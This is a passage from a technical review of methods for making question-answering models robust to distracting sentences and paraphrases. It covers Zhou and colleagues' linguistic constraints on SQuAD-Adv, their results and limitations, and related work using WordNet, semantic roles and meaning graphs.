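1. Train the base model in the ordinary way, and give the constraint networks and weights their starting values.
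2. Take a small batch of questions and compute $q^*$ from the current model and constraints.
3. Update the base model to give more probability to the correct answer and, to a lesser extent, to imitate $q^*$.
4. Update the constraint networks so that the total score $s$ moves towards +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, by minimizing the squared difference.
5. Update the weights $\lambda$ to raise the probability that $q^*$ gives to the correct answer.
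6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the results stop improving.

The positive examples in step 4 are correct answers and sentences that preserve the meaning, while the negative examples are irrelevant sentences and sentences that change the meaning. The constraints therefore depend on altered training examples as well as the databases.

Ganchev and colleagues' original algorithm also alternates between adjusting the distribution and updating the model. Li (2022) notes in *Neural Learning with Logic for Data Efficiency* that people who train neural networks often prefer a single update to this alternation. Training in small batches is a compromise, since each batch needs only one pass through the steps.

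In step 3, the base model maximizes

$$\log p(y_{\text{correct}}) + \beta \sum_y q^*(y)\log p(y),$$

with $\beta = 0.005$. That is a very small weight. In the 1780s example, the two terms together amount to a target of 0.998 for Philadelphia and 0.002 for New York, where ordinary training would use 1 and 0. The effect is like extremely weak label smoothing. Zhou and colleagues argue that posterior regularisation reduces overfitting by penalising the ordinary loss, but with so little weight on imitation, this step can't contribute much. Hu and colleagues gave imitation a far larger role in their first paper, where its share of the loss on the opinion task started at zero and rose towards 1 during training.

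After training, a developer can use either the base model or the adjusted distribution $q^*$. Ganchev and colleagues found that using $q^*$ at test time generally helped when the constraints made sense for the test data. The two papers from 2016 report similar results. In the first, a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative was right 87.2% of the time without the "but" rule. After training with the rule, the network alone reached 88.8%, and the adjusted distribution reached 89.3%. Applying the rule only after ordinary training gave 87.9%, so most of the improvement came from training with it.

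Zhou and colleagues use $q^*$. This is probably necessary, because imitation has so little weight that the base model can hardly learn the constraints. The drawback is that the system must extract pairs and look them up in WordNet and ConceptNet for every new question.

### How far a confident model will move

The targets in step 4 limit how much the constraints can change the model's answers. If the right sentence scores exactly +1 and the wrong one exactly −1, the gap of 2 multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4. This overturns a wrong answer only if its base probability is below about 0.88, assuming the right answer has the rest. Raising $C$ alone doesn't help, because the targets apply to the total score and the networks would learn to produce smaller values to compensate. Step 5 can push the weights higher, so the limit isn't strict.

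An over-stable answer is harder for linguistic constraints to correct when the base model is also over-confident in the statistical sense. When Welbl and colleagues replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" in a question, BERT repeated its old answer with a probability of 0.99. If another candidate had the remaining 0.01, the constraints would need a gap of about 4.6 on the natural-log scale to reverse the order. Training on altered examples may reduce the model's confidence before the constraints apply.

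### The adjusted probabilities need not be calibrated

The formula does not ensure that answers with a $q^*$ of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, even if the base model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a well-calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.7 to its answer and 0.3 to the only alternative. The answer's sentence agrees with the question and scores +1, while the alternative's scores −1. The adjusted probability $q^*$ is then about 0.95. If the base model's probabilities already reflected this agreement, the answer is still right 70% of the time, so $q^*$ is over-confident by about 25 percentage points.

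The increase would be justified if the agreement were new evidence of the right strength. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds between two answers by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one answer is right than if the other is. The method multiplies the odds by 7.4 in this example, but that figure comes from the targets of +1 and −1 rather than from a count of how often agreeing sentences contain the right answer. In their second paper, Hu and colleagues described the factor $e^s$ as a kind of likelihood, with the network's output as the prior. Zhou and colleagues instead explicitly treat it as a score for whether an answer is reasonable.

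Step 5 adds a push towards certainty. It raises the average probability of the correct answer, not the average logarithm of that probability, and the difference matters. Take a group of similar questions, each with two candidates, where the favoured one is right 70% of the time. If $q^*$ gives the favoured candidate a probability of $r$, the average probability of the correct answer is

$$0.7\,r + 0.3\,(1 - r) = 0.3 + 0.4\,r.$$

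This keeps rising until $r$ reaches 1, so the best value under this objective is complete certainty. With the logarithm, the best value would be 0.7. Only three weights are trained this way, and they apply to all questions, which limits the effect. Still, a system that used $q^*$ to decide when to abstain would first have to recalibrate it, for example by temperature scaling on separate questions.

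## What the experiment with linguistic constraints found, and what it leaves unshown

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on SQuAD-Adv, a dataset they built for the purpose. It has 120,280 training items and 23,603 test items of three types: original SQuAD questions, meaning-changing examples and meaning-preserving examples. The meaning-changing examples include passages from AddSent, which end with a distracting sentence. The researchers made the meaning-preserving examples by substituting synonyms, such as "television" and "TV" or "prizes" and "awards".

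They used three base models. R-Net and Mnemonic Reader (MemReader for short) were among the best on SQuAD apart from those based on BERT, and the third was the base version of BERT itself. They trained these models in up to four ways:

- ordinary training, on original questions only;
- adversarial training, on all of SQuAD-Adv;
- feature input, also on SQuAD-Adv, with 74 extra numbers attached to each word to describe such things as its part of speech and entity type;
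- linguistic constraints, also on SQuAD-Adv, with the constraints adjusting the model's output probabilities.

The experiment did not include BERT with feature input, because BERT's input has a fixed form. The most important comparison is between adversarial training and the constraints, because both kinds of model learned from the same altered examples.

### The main results

The table gives F1 scores. The last column covers all three types of test item together.

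| Base model | Training | Original | Meaning-changing | Meaning-preserving | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Net | ordinary | 74.9 | 37.9 | 65.1 | 60.0 |
| | adversarial | 68.3 | 65.6 | 63.0 | 66.1 |
| | feature input | 69.7 | 63.3 | 64.4 | 66.3 |
| | constraints | 69.8 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| MemReader | ordinary | 76.5 | 41.9 | 67.0 | 62.5 |
| | adversarial | 69.3 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 67.8 |
| | feature input | 71.8 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 68.2 |
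| | constraints | 72.8 | 72.4 | 69.7 | 71.9 |
| BERT | ordinary | 82.7 | 48.8 | 73.1 | 68.9 |
| | adversarial | 79.0 | 84.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| | constraints | 82.8 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

Adversarial training raised MemReader's score on meaning-changing items from 41.9 to 69.0 but lowered its score on meaning-preserving ones from 67.0 to 63.6. The constraints raised both scores above those of ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can't balance the two failures, and they say their findings for MemReader also hold for the other two models.

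That is true of R-Net but not of BERT, the strongest of the three models. Adversarial training alone, which retrains the model on both kinds of altered example, reduced both of BERT's failures, improving its results from 48.8 to 84.1 on one type and from 73.1 to 76.5 on the other. The constraints then added 1.6 and 4.3 points, a useful but much smaller gain overall.

The constraints also helped on the original, unaltered questions. Compared with adversarial training, BERT gained 3.8 points on these, nearly as much as on the reworded questions, and MemReader gained 3.5. Better recognition of synonyms and antonyms could explain some of this, since ordinary SQuAD questions often use different words from the passage. But the gains also suggest that the constraints undo some general damage from adversarial training.

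The constraints didn't undo all of MemReader's loss on original questions, where it still scored 3.7 points lower than after ordinary training. Which version is better therefore depends on what people ask. If we leave out the reworded questions, the constrained version scores higher overall only when more than about 11% of the questions have been edited in ways that change their meaning. The overall scores imply that this share was about a third in SQuAD-Adv's test. BERT with the constraints showed no such loss on original questions.

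The constraints may have done better than feature input because they carried more relevant knowledge, regardless of where it entered the model. The 74 features describe single words, while the constraints use relations between pairs of words. Zhou and colleagues note that knowing that "1790s" and "1780s" differ is more useful than knowing that both are dates. But they argue that adjusting the output works better because word features can fade as they pass through a network's layers. A fairer comparison would have given the networks the same pair labels as input.

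### Training on one kind of alteration and testing on the other

The most favourable results come from models trained on only one type of altered example and tested on the other. The scores are again F1, and the column for ordinary training repeats the earlier figures for comparison.

| Altered examples in training | Test items | Base model | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Constraints |
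|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| meaning-changing | meaning-preserving | R-Net | 65.1 | 51.7 | 67.5 |
| | | MemReader | 67.0 | 52.0 | 68.4 |
| | | BERT | 73.1 | 26.4 | 66.1 |
| meaning-preserving | meaning-changing | R-Net | 37.9 | 33.4 | 49.5 |
| | | MemReader | 41.9 | 35.5 | 55.9 |
| | | BERT | 48.8 | 48.8 | 77.2 |

Training BERT on meaning-changing examples alone cut its score on reworded questions from 73.1 to 26.4. Adding the constraints raised it to 66.1, still below its score without any altered examples. The scores of R-Net and MemReader fell less, and with the constraints they slightly exceeded their original levels.

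Adversarial training on reworded questions left BERT's score on meaning-changing items unchanged at 48.8, another exception to the claim that reducing one failure increases the other. With the constraints, BERT scored 77.2, only 8.5 points below its score after training on both types.

These gains can't come from memorising the kind of alteration in the test, because the models hadn't trained on it. Such memorisation was the main doubt about retraining on AddSent. Something in the constraints carried over from one type of alteration to the other, but it is harder to establish whether that was knowledge of word meanings.

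### Questions with no answer

Zhou and colleagues let every model choose "unanswerable" as a response, and the meaning-changing examples included questions that can't be answered from the passage. They left these questions out of the evaluation because most models had learned to pick "unanswerable" as a strategy. This was reasonable, since such a model would have scored well on these questions without detecting what made them unanswerable.

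But dropping the unanswerable questions creates the opposite problem. When every scored question has an answer, declining to answer is always wrong, so anything that makes a model decline less often will raise its score. The experiment also doesn't test whether the constraints help a model decline when it should. It leaves out questions like the Canada question, one of the examples used to introduce the method.

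In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) measured how large this effect can be. They trained BERT on either SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0 and added distracting sentences to the passages of answerable questions, much as AddSent does. The table gives F1 scores.

| BERT's training | Original passage | With a distracting sentence |
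|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 88.4 | 63.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0, free to decline | 78.4 | 55.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer | 88.5 | 69.6 |

BERT appeared less robust after training on unanswerable questions because the distractor made it switch from the right answer to "unanswerable". This happened on 14.7% of the questions for BERT and 20.5% for RoBERTa. When Tran and colleagues removed the option of declining, without adding any linguistic knowledge, BERT gained 14.4 points on the altered passages and overtook the version trained on SQuAD 1.1. It also gained 10.1 points on the original passages.

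The constraints could have a similar effect. If a program scores "no answer" as zero, every sentence that agrees with the question becomes more probable relative to declining. This could explain part of the improvement on original questions, where adversarial training had lowered all three models' scores by 3.7 to 7.2 points. Welbl and colleagues saw a similar drop on answerable questions after training BERT to decline questions with swapped names.

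Answering more often could also account for much of the recovery from 26.4 to 66.1. A model trained only on meaning-changing examples has seen many altered questions whose right answer is "unanswerable", so it may well decline any question that doesn't closely match the passage, including a harmless rewording. One could test this by comparing both versions of BERT again without letting either decline. If the version without constraints then scored 60, say, most of the apparent benefit would have come from answering more often.

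The rise from 48.8 to 77.2 is harder to dismiss in this way. Those models were trained on reworded questions, which all have answers, so the training did little to teach them to decline. This 28-point gain is therefore better evidence for the constraints than the larger, 40-point gain in the other direction.

### Which constraints matter

Zhou and colleagues also removed constraints from MemReader to see how much each one contributed. The table gives F1 scores after training on both types of altered example.

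| Constraints used | Meaning-changing | Meaning-preserving |
|---|---|---|
| none (adversarial training) | 69.0 | 63.6 |
| predicate only | 66.3 | 63.3 |
| lexical only | 70.2 | 66.8 |
| entity only | 70.5 | 66.3 |
| lexical and predicate | 71.0 | 67.4 |
| entity and predicate | 71.6 | 66.5 |
| entity and lexical | 71.8 | 69.2 |
| all three | 72.4 | 69.7 |

The entity and lexical constraints together provide most of the benefit. Adding the predicate constraint, which compares verbs, raises the scores by a further 0.6 and 0.5 points. The entity and lexical constraints each help about as much with changes of meaning as with synonyms, though we might expect the entity constraint to help mainly with changes of meaning and the lexical constraint mainly with synonyms.

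The predicate constraint alone did worse than adversarial training, scoring 66.3 against 69.0 on meaning-changing items and 63.3 against 63.6 on meaning-preserving ones. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary of the experiment that any single constraint is better than none. Zhou and colleagues write that the predicate constraint contributes less because fewer of their altered examples involve verbs and because judging verbs is less precise than comparing names and other words.

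The predicate constraint's failure also suggests that the benefit of the entity and lexical constraints depends on what they contain. The predicate constraint uses neither WordNet nor ConceptNet, but it goes through the same posterior regularisation as the other two, and a network learns it from the same examples. If adjusting the output with any trained score were enough to improve the results, the predicate constraint should have helped.

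Some of the constraints, however, need neither WordNet nor ConceptNet: the rules that match identical words and treat different names as different things. Word matching alone can be powerful, as Weissenborn and colleagues found, but an experiment that keeps these rules and removes the databases is still missing. Removing the databases would probably lower performance more on reworded questions than on passages where the distractor contains a different name, because "TV" and "television" don't match as strings.

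### Test items that the databases already cover

A remedy has an advantage on a test built from the same resources it uses. In SQuAD-Adv the overlap may be considerable, because AddSent and the lexical constraint both take their antonyms from WordNet, and the synonyms in the meaning-preserving items may be listed there too. When the substitution and the label come from the same WordNet entry, the method only has to look up the edit that produced the test item.

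AddSent replaces names with near neighbours from GloVe, which the constraints don't use. But the entity constraint should still catch nearly every such replacement, because it marks unlinked names as different by default. In one of the published examples, it detected the mismatch between "Prussia" and "Warsaw" and lowered the probability of the wrong answer, "1313". The rule is sensible and would also work on other texts, though it will perform best on a test made of swapped names. It wrongly marks two names for the same thing as different when the databases don't link them, and a synonym test built from listed words would seldom reveal this error.

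*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) also built its remedy around AddSent's edits, giving a model extra help with semantic relations because AddSent uses antonyms.

Errors in the test could also favour the method. Chiang's findings make it likely that synonym substitution changed the meaning of some SQuAD-Adv questions that were supposed to keep their meaning. A method that accepts every listed synonym would be marked correct for keeping the original answer to those questions, even though that answer is no longer right.

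The cross-type result is the best answer to these objections. A model trained only on reworded questions had no examples of distracting sentences to learn from, yet the constraints raised BERT's score on meaning-changing items by 28 points. This shows that the constraints can replace a particular kind of training example, but not that they would work on alterations the databases and rules don't cover. The overlap would make the cross-type gain larger, since the constraints would supply the knowledge that the training examples had left out.

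A simple attack from Tran and colleagues suggests where the constraints would fail. In one example, the question asks which choice is typically left "independent", and the attack adds a sentence about a choice that is typically left "not independent". Such sentences lowered the F1 of BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 from 84.8 to 24.2, mostly because the model declined to answer. The constraint rules don't connect "not" with the word after it, so they would match "independent" with "independent" and label the pair equivalent. They would probably count the added sentence as a good match for the question.

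### A hundred errors

To see why the method still failed, Zhou and colleagues examined 100 of its errors on altered examples.

| Cause | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the toolkits missed basic verbs, adjectives or other words, so there was nothing to compare | 28% | "be colonized" not recognised as a verb |
| the toolkits failed to group words into one entity, which produced wrong pairs | 31% | "15 June 1520" |
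| the method assigned the wrong relation to a pair | 12% | |
| the base model was at fault | 29% | |

The toolkits account for 59% of the errors, and gaps or mistakes in the relations for only 12%. Better text processing therefore seems more useful than a larger database. In the published examples, for instance, the program didn't recognise "Doctor Who" as an entity or "dates back to" as a verb phrase, and it never compared "history" with "historical" because it only pairs words with the same part of speech.

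The 12% figure for databases is low partly because of the test. If the altered words came from lists that the method also uses, those lists would rarely lack a relation it needed. The figure could be much higher on questions that people had reworded freely.

It is also hard to say how many errors better toolkits would prevent. When the program extracts nothing to compare, the answer comes from the base model, so the errors in the first row are also the base model's errors. Without a similar count for correct answers, we can't tell whether missing pairs make errors more likely. If the toolkits also missed words in 28% of the questions that the method got right, those failures would do little to explain the errors.

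### Variation between runs, and confidence

The paper reports no repeated training runs or significance tests. There are probably thousands of test items of each type, so the choice of items alone would be unlikely to move a score by much more than a point. But retraining the same network with different random starting values can also change the score, and a single run doesn't show by how much. The gains of about half a point from the predicate constraint are too small to interpret without this information. The large cross-type gains are probably not due to chance.

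The results for meaning-changing items show a hint of such variation. With the constraints, MemReader's exact match rose by 8.2 points over adversarial training, from 58.5 to 66.7, but its F1 rose by only 3.4. R-Net gained more in F1 (5.2 points) than in exact match (2.1). The constraints can only move an answer to another sentence, and moving it to the right one normally raises F1 at least as much as exact match. MemReader's larger gain in exact match must therefore come partly from differences in what the network learned, either because of joint training with the constraints or by chance.

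The experiment also does not measure calibration, so its results are evidence about over-stability and over-sensitivity but not about over-confidence in the statistical sense. A constrained model could make fewer mistakes on meaning-changing items and still assign a probability of 0.99 to each remaining wrong answer.

### Later work

According to the citation index AMiner, 18 papers cite the journal version by Zhou and colleagues. There seems to be no independent replication. *Event Knowledge Incorporation with Posterior Regularization for Event-Centric Question Answering* comes closest in technique and reports better exact match scores than strong baselines on two datasets. But its constraints use knowledge about events, so its results support posterior regularisation more than they support the use of synonyms and antonyms.

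Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Understanding-Oriented Robust Machine Reading Comprehension Model*, describe the constraints in their review of earlier research. They evaluate their own model on other datasets: DuReader_robust and the two sets of paraphrases by Gan and Ng. They also object that people may never ask generated test questions, which applies to SQuAD-Adv too. No list of substitutions covers all the ways real users ask how old someone was when they died.

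*Overview of CCL23-Eval Task 9* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2023) also cites the method without testing it, but describes a competition whose design would suit a test of the claim about reducing both failures at once. The competition uses multiple-choice reading questions from Chinese college entrance exams. People wrote two altered versions of each question, one in which the options stay right or wrong as before and one in which this is reversed. For example, where an option states that wetlands supply "all" the materials people need, one version uses another word for "all" and the other uses "some". Half of the final score depends on the share of questions for which a system gets all three versions right.

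The winning team, using language models including GPT-4, answered 66.3% of the original questions correctly but got all three versions right only 32.6% of the time. The best of the smaller models scored 48.3% and 6.3% on the same two measures.

SQuAD-Adv reports a separate average for each type of change, which can't show whether a model handles both types on the same question. With the constraints, MemReader's exact match was 66.7% on meaning-changing items and 58.7% on meaning-preserving ones. If the items came in pairs, the model could have answered both correctly in anywhere from 25.4% to 58.7% of pairs. At the lower end, it would avoid only one of the two failures on most questions.

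## Other experiments that give models linguistic knowledge

Zhou and colleagues apply linguistic knowledge to a model's output probabilities. Other researchers have added it to the input, the attention or the word vectors, and some have used sentence structure instead of relations between words. Most of them tested only passages with distractors, so their results are mainly about over-stability.

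### WordNet features and AddSentDiverse

A model retrained on AddSent can learn to ignore the last sentence and the stock wrong answers. To remove both cues, Wang and Bansal built the training set AddSentDiverse in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. They inserted each distractor at a random place in the passage and drew its wrong answer from all the SQuAD training answers of the right type. They mixed one altered example with every four ordinary ones and trained a version of BiDAF that uses ELMo's context-dependent word vectors. The table gives F1 scores.

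| Training | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddSent with the distractor first | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original questions | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| with AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 46.9 |
| with AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 77.1 |

These scores show that the AddSent-trained model had relied mainly on the distractor's position, which Jia and Liang's experiment had left unclear. Moving the distractor to the front lowered the model's score by about 28 points, and also changing the wrong answers, as AddSentMod does, lowered it by only another five.

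Wang and Bansal then added two WordNet features to each word of the question and the passage. The first indicates whether the other text contains a synonym of the word, and the second indicates whether it contains an antonym.

| Training | Ordinary SQuAD, without → with features | AddSent, without → with features |
|---|---|---|
| original questions | 84.7 → 84.6 | 42.5 → 44.6 |
| with AddSentDiverse | 83.5 → 84.5 | 77.0 → 78.9 |

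They conclude that the features make a model more robust only in combination with adversarial training, because ordinary SQuAD has too few examples that teach a model to use them. But the features raised the AddSent score by about two points with or without adversarial training. The combination mattered on ordinary questions, where adversarial training had lowered the score and the features recovered most of the loss.

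Wang and Bansal found that 46 of the final model's errors on AddSent were answers taken from the distractor. Most of these distractors contained swapped names, which the features don't cover, or were malformed and actually answered the question. Another 88 errors were on questions that the model also got wrong without a distractor. Better knowledge of antonyms could therefore have prevented few of the remaining errors.

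### WordNet links in attention

Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each word's representation draws on the representations of other words. Wang and Jiang (2018), in *Explicit Utilization of General Knowledge in Machine Reading Comprehension*, used WordNet to guide it. Their model, the Knowledge Aided Reader, works as follows:

1. It links two words if a chain of at most three WordNet relations connects a sense of one to a sense of the other. For example, keratin is a substance in feathers, a feather is part of a bird, and a parrot is a bird, so "keratin" is linked to "parrot".
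2. Before comparing the question with the passage, it adds information to each word's representation from the passage words linked to it.
3. When passage words draw on each other, each one draws only on the words linked to it, not on the whole passage.

The Knowledge Aided Reader scored 60.1 F1 on AddSent and 72.3 on AddOneSent. The best of the five earlier models scored 58.5 and 67.0, but did slightly better than the Knowledge Aided Reader on ordinary questions. When Wang and Jiang replaced both knowledge-based steps with standard attention, F1 fell by 4.2 points on ordinary questions, 7.8 on AddSent and 9.1 on AddOneSent. When they trained the model on 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the SQuAD training questions, it outperformed SAN and QANet on ordinary questions and on both distractor tests. Their explanation is that the same link appears in many passages, so a model that learns to use it from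 a few examples can apply it to many more.

Adding links helped only up to a point. The development score was 82.8 with synonyms only, peaked at 84.9 with chains of up to three relations, and fell to 83.8 with five. By then, each word had more than five links on average, and many were irrelevant.

It is less clear that knowledge of word meanings produced the gains on distractors. A link records that two words are related but not how. Two members of the same category are two relations apart, one up to the category and one down, so "Canada" and "America" would probably be linked just as synonyms are. A model can't use such a link to recognize that a sentence is about the wrong country. The gains could instead come from the third step, which limits each passage word to about two others on average. The comparison removed that step together with the second. Replacing the WordNet links with the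 same number of random ones would separate the two explanations.

Wu and Xu (2020), in *A Multi-Task Learning Machine Reading Comprehension Model for Noisy Document*, used the same WordNet links, added other knowledge sources, and trained their model to predict whether a question is unanswerable. The model scored 65.5 on AddSent, 5.4 points above the Knowledge Aided Reader, but only 0.2 points more on AddOneSent and 2.5 fewer on ordinary questions. Its training data also included unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, about half of which contain small edits that change the meaning. Wu and Xu report that both the knowledge and the extra prediction task helped, but don't give separate figures.

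### Matching the parts of a sentence

Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom, when and where in a sentence. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Reading Comprehension Models by Leveraging Syntax Prior*, used it to split a question into phrases. For each phrase, a network finds the most similar phrase in a candidate sentence, then estimates the probability $p_{\text{sent}}$ that the sentence contains the answer. An answer that starts at word $i$ and ends at word $j$ of sentence $k$ gets the score

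$$p_{\text{start}}(i)\; p_{\text{end}}(j)\; p_{\text{sent}}(k)^{0.25}.$$

This method is close to Zhou and colleagues'. Multiplying by $p_{\text{sent}}^{0.25}$ equals multiplying by $e^s$ with $s = 0.25 \log p_{\text{sent}}$, so semantic roles here also adjust the output one sentence at a time.

The table gives F1 scores on AddSent. The second row uses a network that scores sentences by attention, without semantic roles.

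| Sentence score | BiDAF | Mnemonic Reader |
|---|---|---|
| none | 34.2 | 44.7 |
| attention only | 35.4 | 46.0 |
| semantic roles | 36.4 | 46.7 |

More than half of the improvement came from scoring sentences even without semantic roles, which added only 1.0 and 0.7 points. The small exponent limits how much any sentence score can change the answer. If the right sentence had a probability of 0.9 and the distractor 0.1, the odds would shift by a factor of $9^{0.25}$, or about 1.7, which isn't enough to overturn a wrong answer with a base probability above 0.63. The network also trained on easy comparisons, because the wrong sentences were random ones from the same paragraph and rarely resembled the question as closely as a distractor does.

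Chen and Durrett (2020), in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, gave sentence structure a larger role. They split the question and the passage into verbs and the phrases attached to them, and connected phrases that refer to the same thing, such as "Super Bowl 50" and "the game". Their model matches every part of the question with a part of the passage. It scores each match by taking the product of the two parts' BERT vectors, and adds these scores to get the score of the whole alignment. Neighbouring parts of the question must match parts that are close together in the passage. An ordinary BERT model then picks out the answer from the sentence containing the part matched with the question word.

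Chen and Durrett trained their alignment model on SQuAD 1.1 without any altered examples. On questions to which the method applies, it scored 50.5 F1 when AddSent had added a distractor, against 39.2 for ordinary BERT, but it scored 3.3 points lower than BERT on unaltered passages. A version that matched each part of the question independently scored 46.8 with the distractor, so about two thirds of the gain didn't depend on fitting the parts together. The model was also more resistant to universal triggers, which are fixed, ungrammatical strings that an attacker adds to passages. On "why" questions, these lowered BERT's score by 16.8 points and the alignment model's by 3.8.

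### Using a bad match as a warning

Of the reading-comprehension experiments here, only Chen and Durrett's also tested confidence. A wrong answer usually requires at least one poor match, such as "Super Bowl 50" with "Champ Bowl", so they measured how far the score of the worst match in an alignment fell below the best score available for that question. They treated a large gap as low confidence.

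On passages with distractors, this gap predicted answer quality much better than BERT's own probabilities did. BERT's most confident answers on these passages were very inaccurate, probably because it was most confident in the distractors most similar to the question. This links over-stability fairly directly to misplaced confidence. Chen and Durrett describe their scores as well calibrated, but they tested only whether confidence separated better answers from worse ones. The gap is not a probability, so it can't be compared with the share of answers that are correct.

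Chen and Durrett also tried a strict rule under which a phrase containing a name could match only a phrase with exactly the same name. F1 rose by 8.6 points to 71.4, but the model answered only 60% of the questions. Using the gap gave a higher F1 at the same coverage. Under the strict rule, the model would correctly refuse to answer the Canada question, since neither sentence mentions Canada. It would also refuse if a question were harmlessly reworded from "America" to "the U.S.", though they didn't test paraphrases. Like Zhou and colleagues' predicate constraint, their method was weaker at comparing verbs than names.

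### Changing the word vectors

*GiBERT* (2020) gave BERT additional word vectors, adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms further apart, and tested it on judging whether two texts are similar. The vectors helped most on datasets with many synonym pairs. On pairs of texts containing antonyms, performance stayed about the same and fell slightly on Quora's duplicate questions, so adding antonym knowledge to the input didn't ensure that the model used it.

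In *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2022) replaced the vectors of randomly chosen words during training with the average of their nearest neighbours in BERT's own vocabulary, using no outside resource. An extra loss kept the model's internal representations of the original and altered texts similar. The table shows F1 before and after adding the method.

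| Test | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 87.3 → 88.5 | 93.3 → 91.8 |
| AddSent | 52.9 → 57.0 | 67.8 → 69.8 |
| AddOneSent | 63.4 → 67.1 | 76.5 → 76.9 |
| Gan and Ng's ordinary paraphrases | 85.3 → 86.3 | 91.0 → 91.5 |
| Gan and Ng's paraphrases aimed at a wrong answer | 56.6 → 60.8 | 79.6 → 80.9 |

The method improved every score on altered items, but the last row covers only 56 questions, so four points there is just over two questions. On AddSent, adding only the neighbour vectors raised BERT base's score by 0.1 points, adding only the loss raised it by 1.5, and adding both raised it by 4.1.

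The training improved results on AddSent even though it teaches a model to treat near neighbours alike, and "Canada" may be a near neighbour of "America". Chen, Ji and Evans found that similar training made BERT worse at detecting antonyms. Both results can hold because a distractor leaves the right answer unchanged, so a model whose answers change less easily can do better on AddSent while getting worse at responding to a changed question. Xu and colleagues didn't include a test in which the right answer changes.

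### Posterior regularisation for questions about events

In *Event Knowledge Incorporation with Posterior Regularization for Event-Centric Question Answering*, Lu, Pergola and colleagues adjusted output probabilities much as Zhou and colleagues did, but with knowledge about events. In one example, the passage describes a mechanical failure on the Peak Tram, and the question asks what led to a suspension. The two datasets they used, ESTER and TORQUE, label the words that name events, such as "struck" in the tram passage.

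For models that mark answers in the passage, a network estimates how likely each event is to answer the question. Each sentence's score is a weighted average over its events, and training pushes that score towards +1 if the sentence contains an answer and −1 if it doesn't. The score then raises or lowers the probability of every word in the sentence.

The base model was RoBERTa. On ESTER, the method raised exact match, the share of questions with an exactly matching answer, from 15.3% to 18.3%, equalling the best earlier result. The gain amounts to about nine more questions out of 301. On TORQUE, exact match stayed at 50.8% and F1 rose by 0.4 points. For models that write out their answers, adjusting the probabilities directly gave unstable results, so Lu and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalised irrelevant events. This raised exact match on ESTER from 24.4% to 26.0%.

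TORQUE also has groups of contrasting questions, and a model gets credit for a group only if it scores at least 80 F1 on every question in it. The method raised the share of groups that earned credit from 36.1% to 37.5%. This measure is closer to a test of over-stability than the overall scores are, but the gain is small. Unlike WordNet's knowledge, the method's knowledge comes from labels that mark which events answer each question, so it trains a model to find answers but not to recognize which words are equivalent.

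### Which failures the studies tested

| Study | Knowledge source | Base model | Meaning-changing items | Meaning-preserving items | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Bansal | WordNet synonyms and antonyms | BiDAF with ELMo | AddSent and variants | no | no |
| Wang and Jiang | WordNet relations | own network | AddSent, AddOneSent | no | no |
| Wu and Xu | WordNet and other sources | own network with ELMo | AddSent, AddOneSent | no | no |
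| Wu and colleagues | semantic roles | BiDAF, Mnemonic Reader | AddSent | no | no |
| Chen and Durrett | semantic roles, shared references | BERT base | AddSent, AddOneSent | no | only whether confidence separates better from worse answers |
| Xu and colleagues | neighbours among BERT's own vectors | BERT base and large | AddSent, AddOneSent | Gan and Ng's paraphrases | no |
| Lu and colleagues | event labels | RoBERTa, UnifiedQA-T5 | contrasting questions in TORQUE | no | no |

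Only Xu and colleagues tested for both over-stability and over-sensitivity, and they used no lexical database. For most of the other methods, we don't know whether reducing over-stability increased over-sensitivity. Nearly all the evidence on changed meanings comes from AddSent and its variants, which don't change the question.

Scores from different papers aren't safe to compare. Ordinary BERT base scored 52.9 on AddSent in Xu and colleagues' experiment and 61.8 in Chen and Durrett's. This gap of about nine points is more than twice the gain either method achieved over its own baseline on the full test.

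### Meaning graphs and large language models

More recent experiments have given language models an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) of the text, which is a graph of the entities and events in each sentence and the relations between them. Two sentences with the same meaning but different grammar can have the same graph, so AMR might reduce over-sensitivity.

In *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) added automatically generated graphs to GPT-4's prompts. They counted an example as helped if the output improved and as hurt if it got worse.

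| Task | Score without graph | Change with graph | Examples helped | Examples hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases | 78.3 | −3.0 | 16.5% | 20.2% |
| Translation | 27.5 | −0.8 | 16.5% | 21.2% |
| Identifying logical fallacies | 55.6 | −0.5 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Extracting events | 39.7 | −3.9 | 4.8% | 11.7% |
| Writing database queries | 43.8 | +0.6 | 4.9% | 4.3% |

The graphs helped on many examples, but it was hard to predict which ones. Idioms were one source of errors. The graph of "Her swan song disappointed her fans" is closer to the graph of a sentence about her bird song than to that of a sentence about her final performance, so it points to the wrong paraphrase. Matching single words by WordNet synonyms could fail in the same way.

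Jin and colleagues argue that a format that simplifies a task in principle may not suit a model trained mostly on ordinary text. Training the model on graphs first could address this. Zhang and colleagues (2025) did so and reported gains of up to 12 F1 points. Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026), in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, tried to reproduce these gains with Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with about 8 billion parameters.

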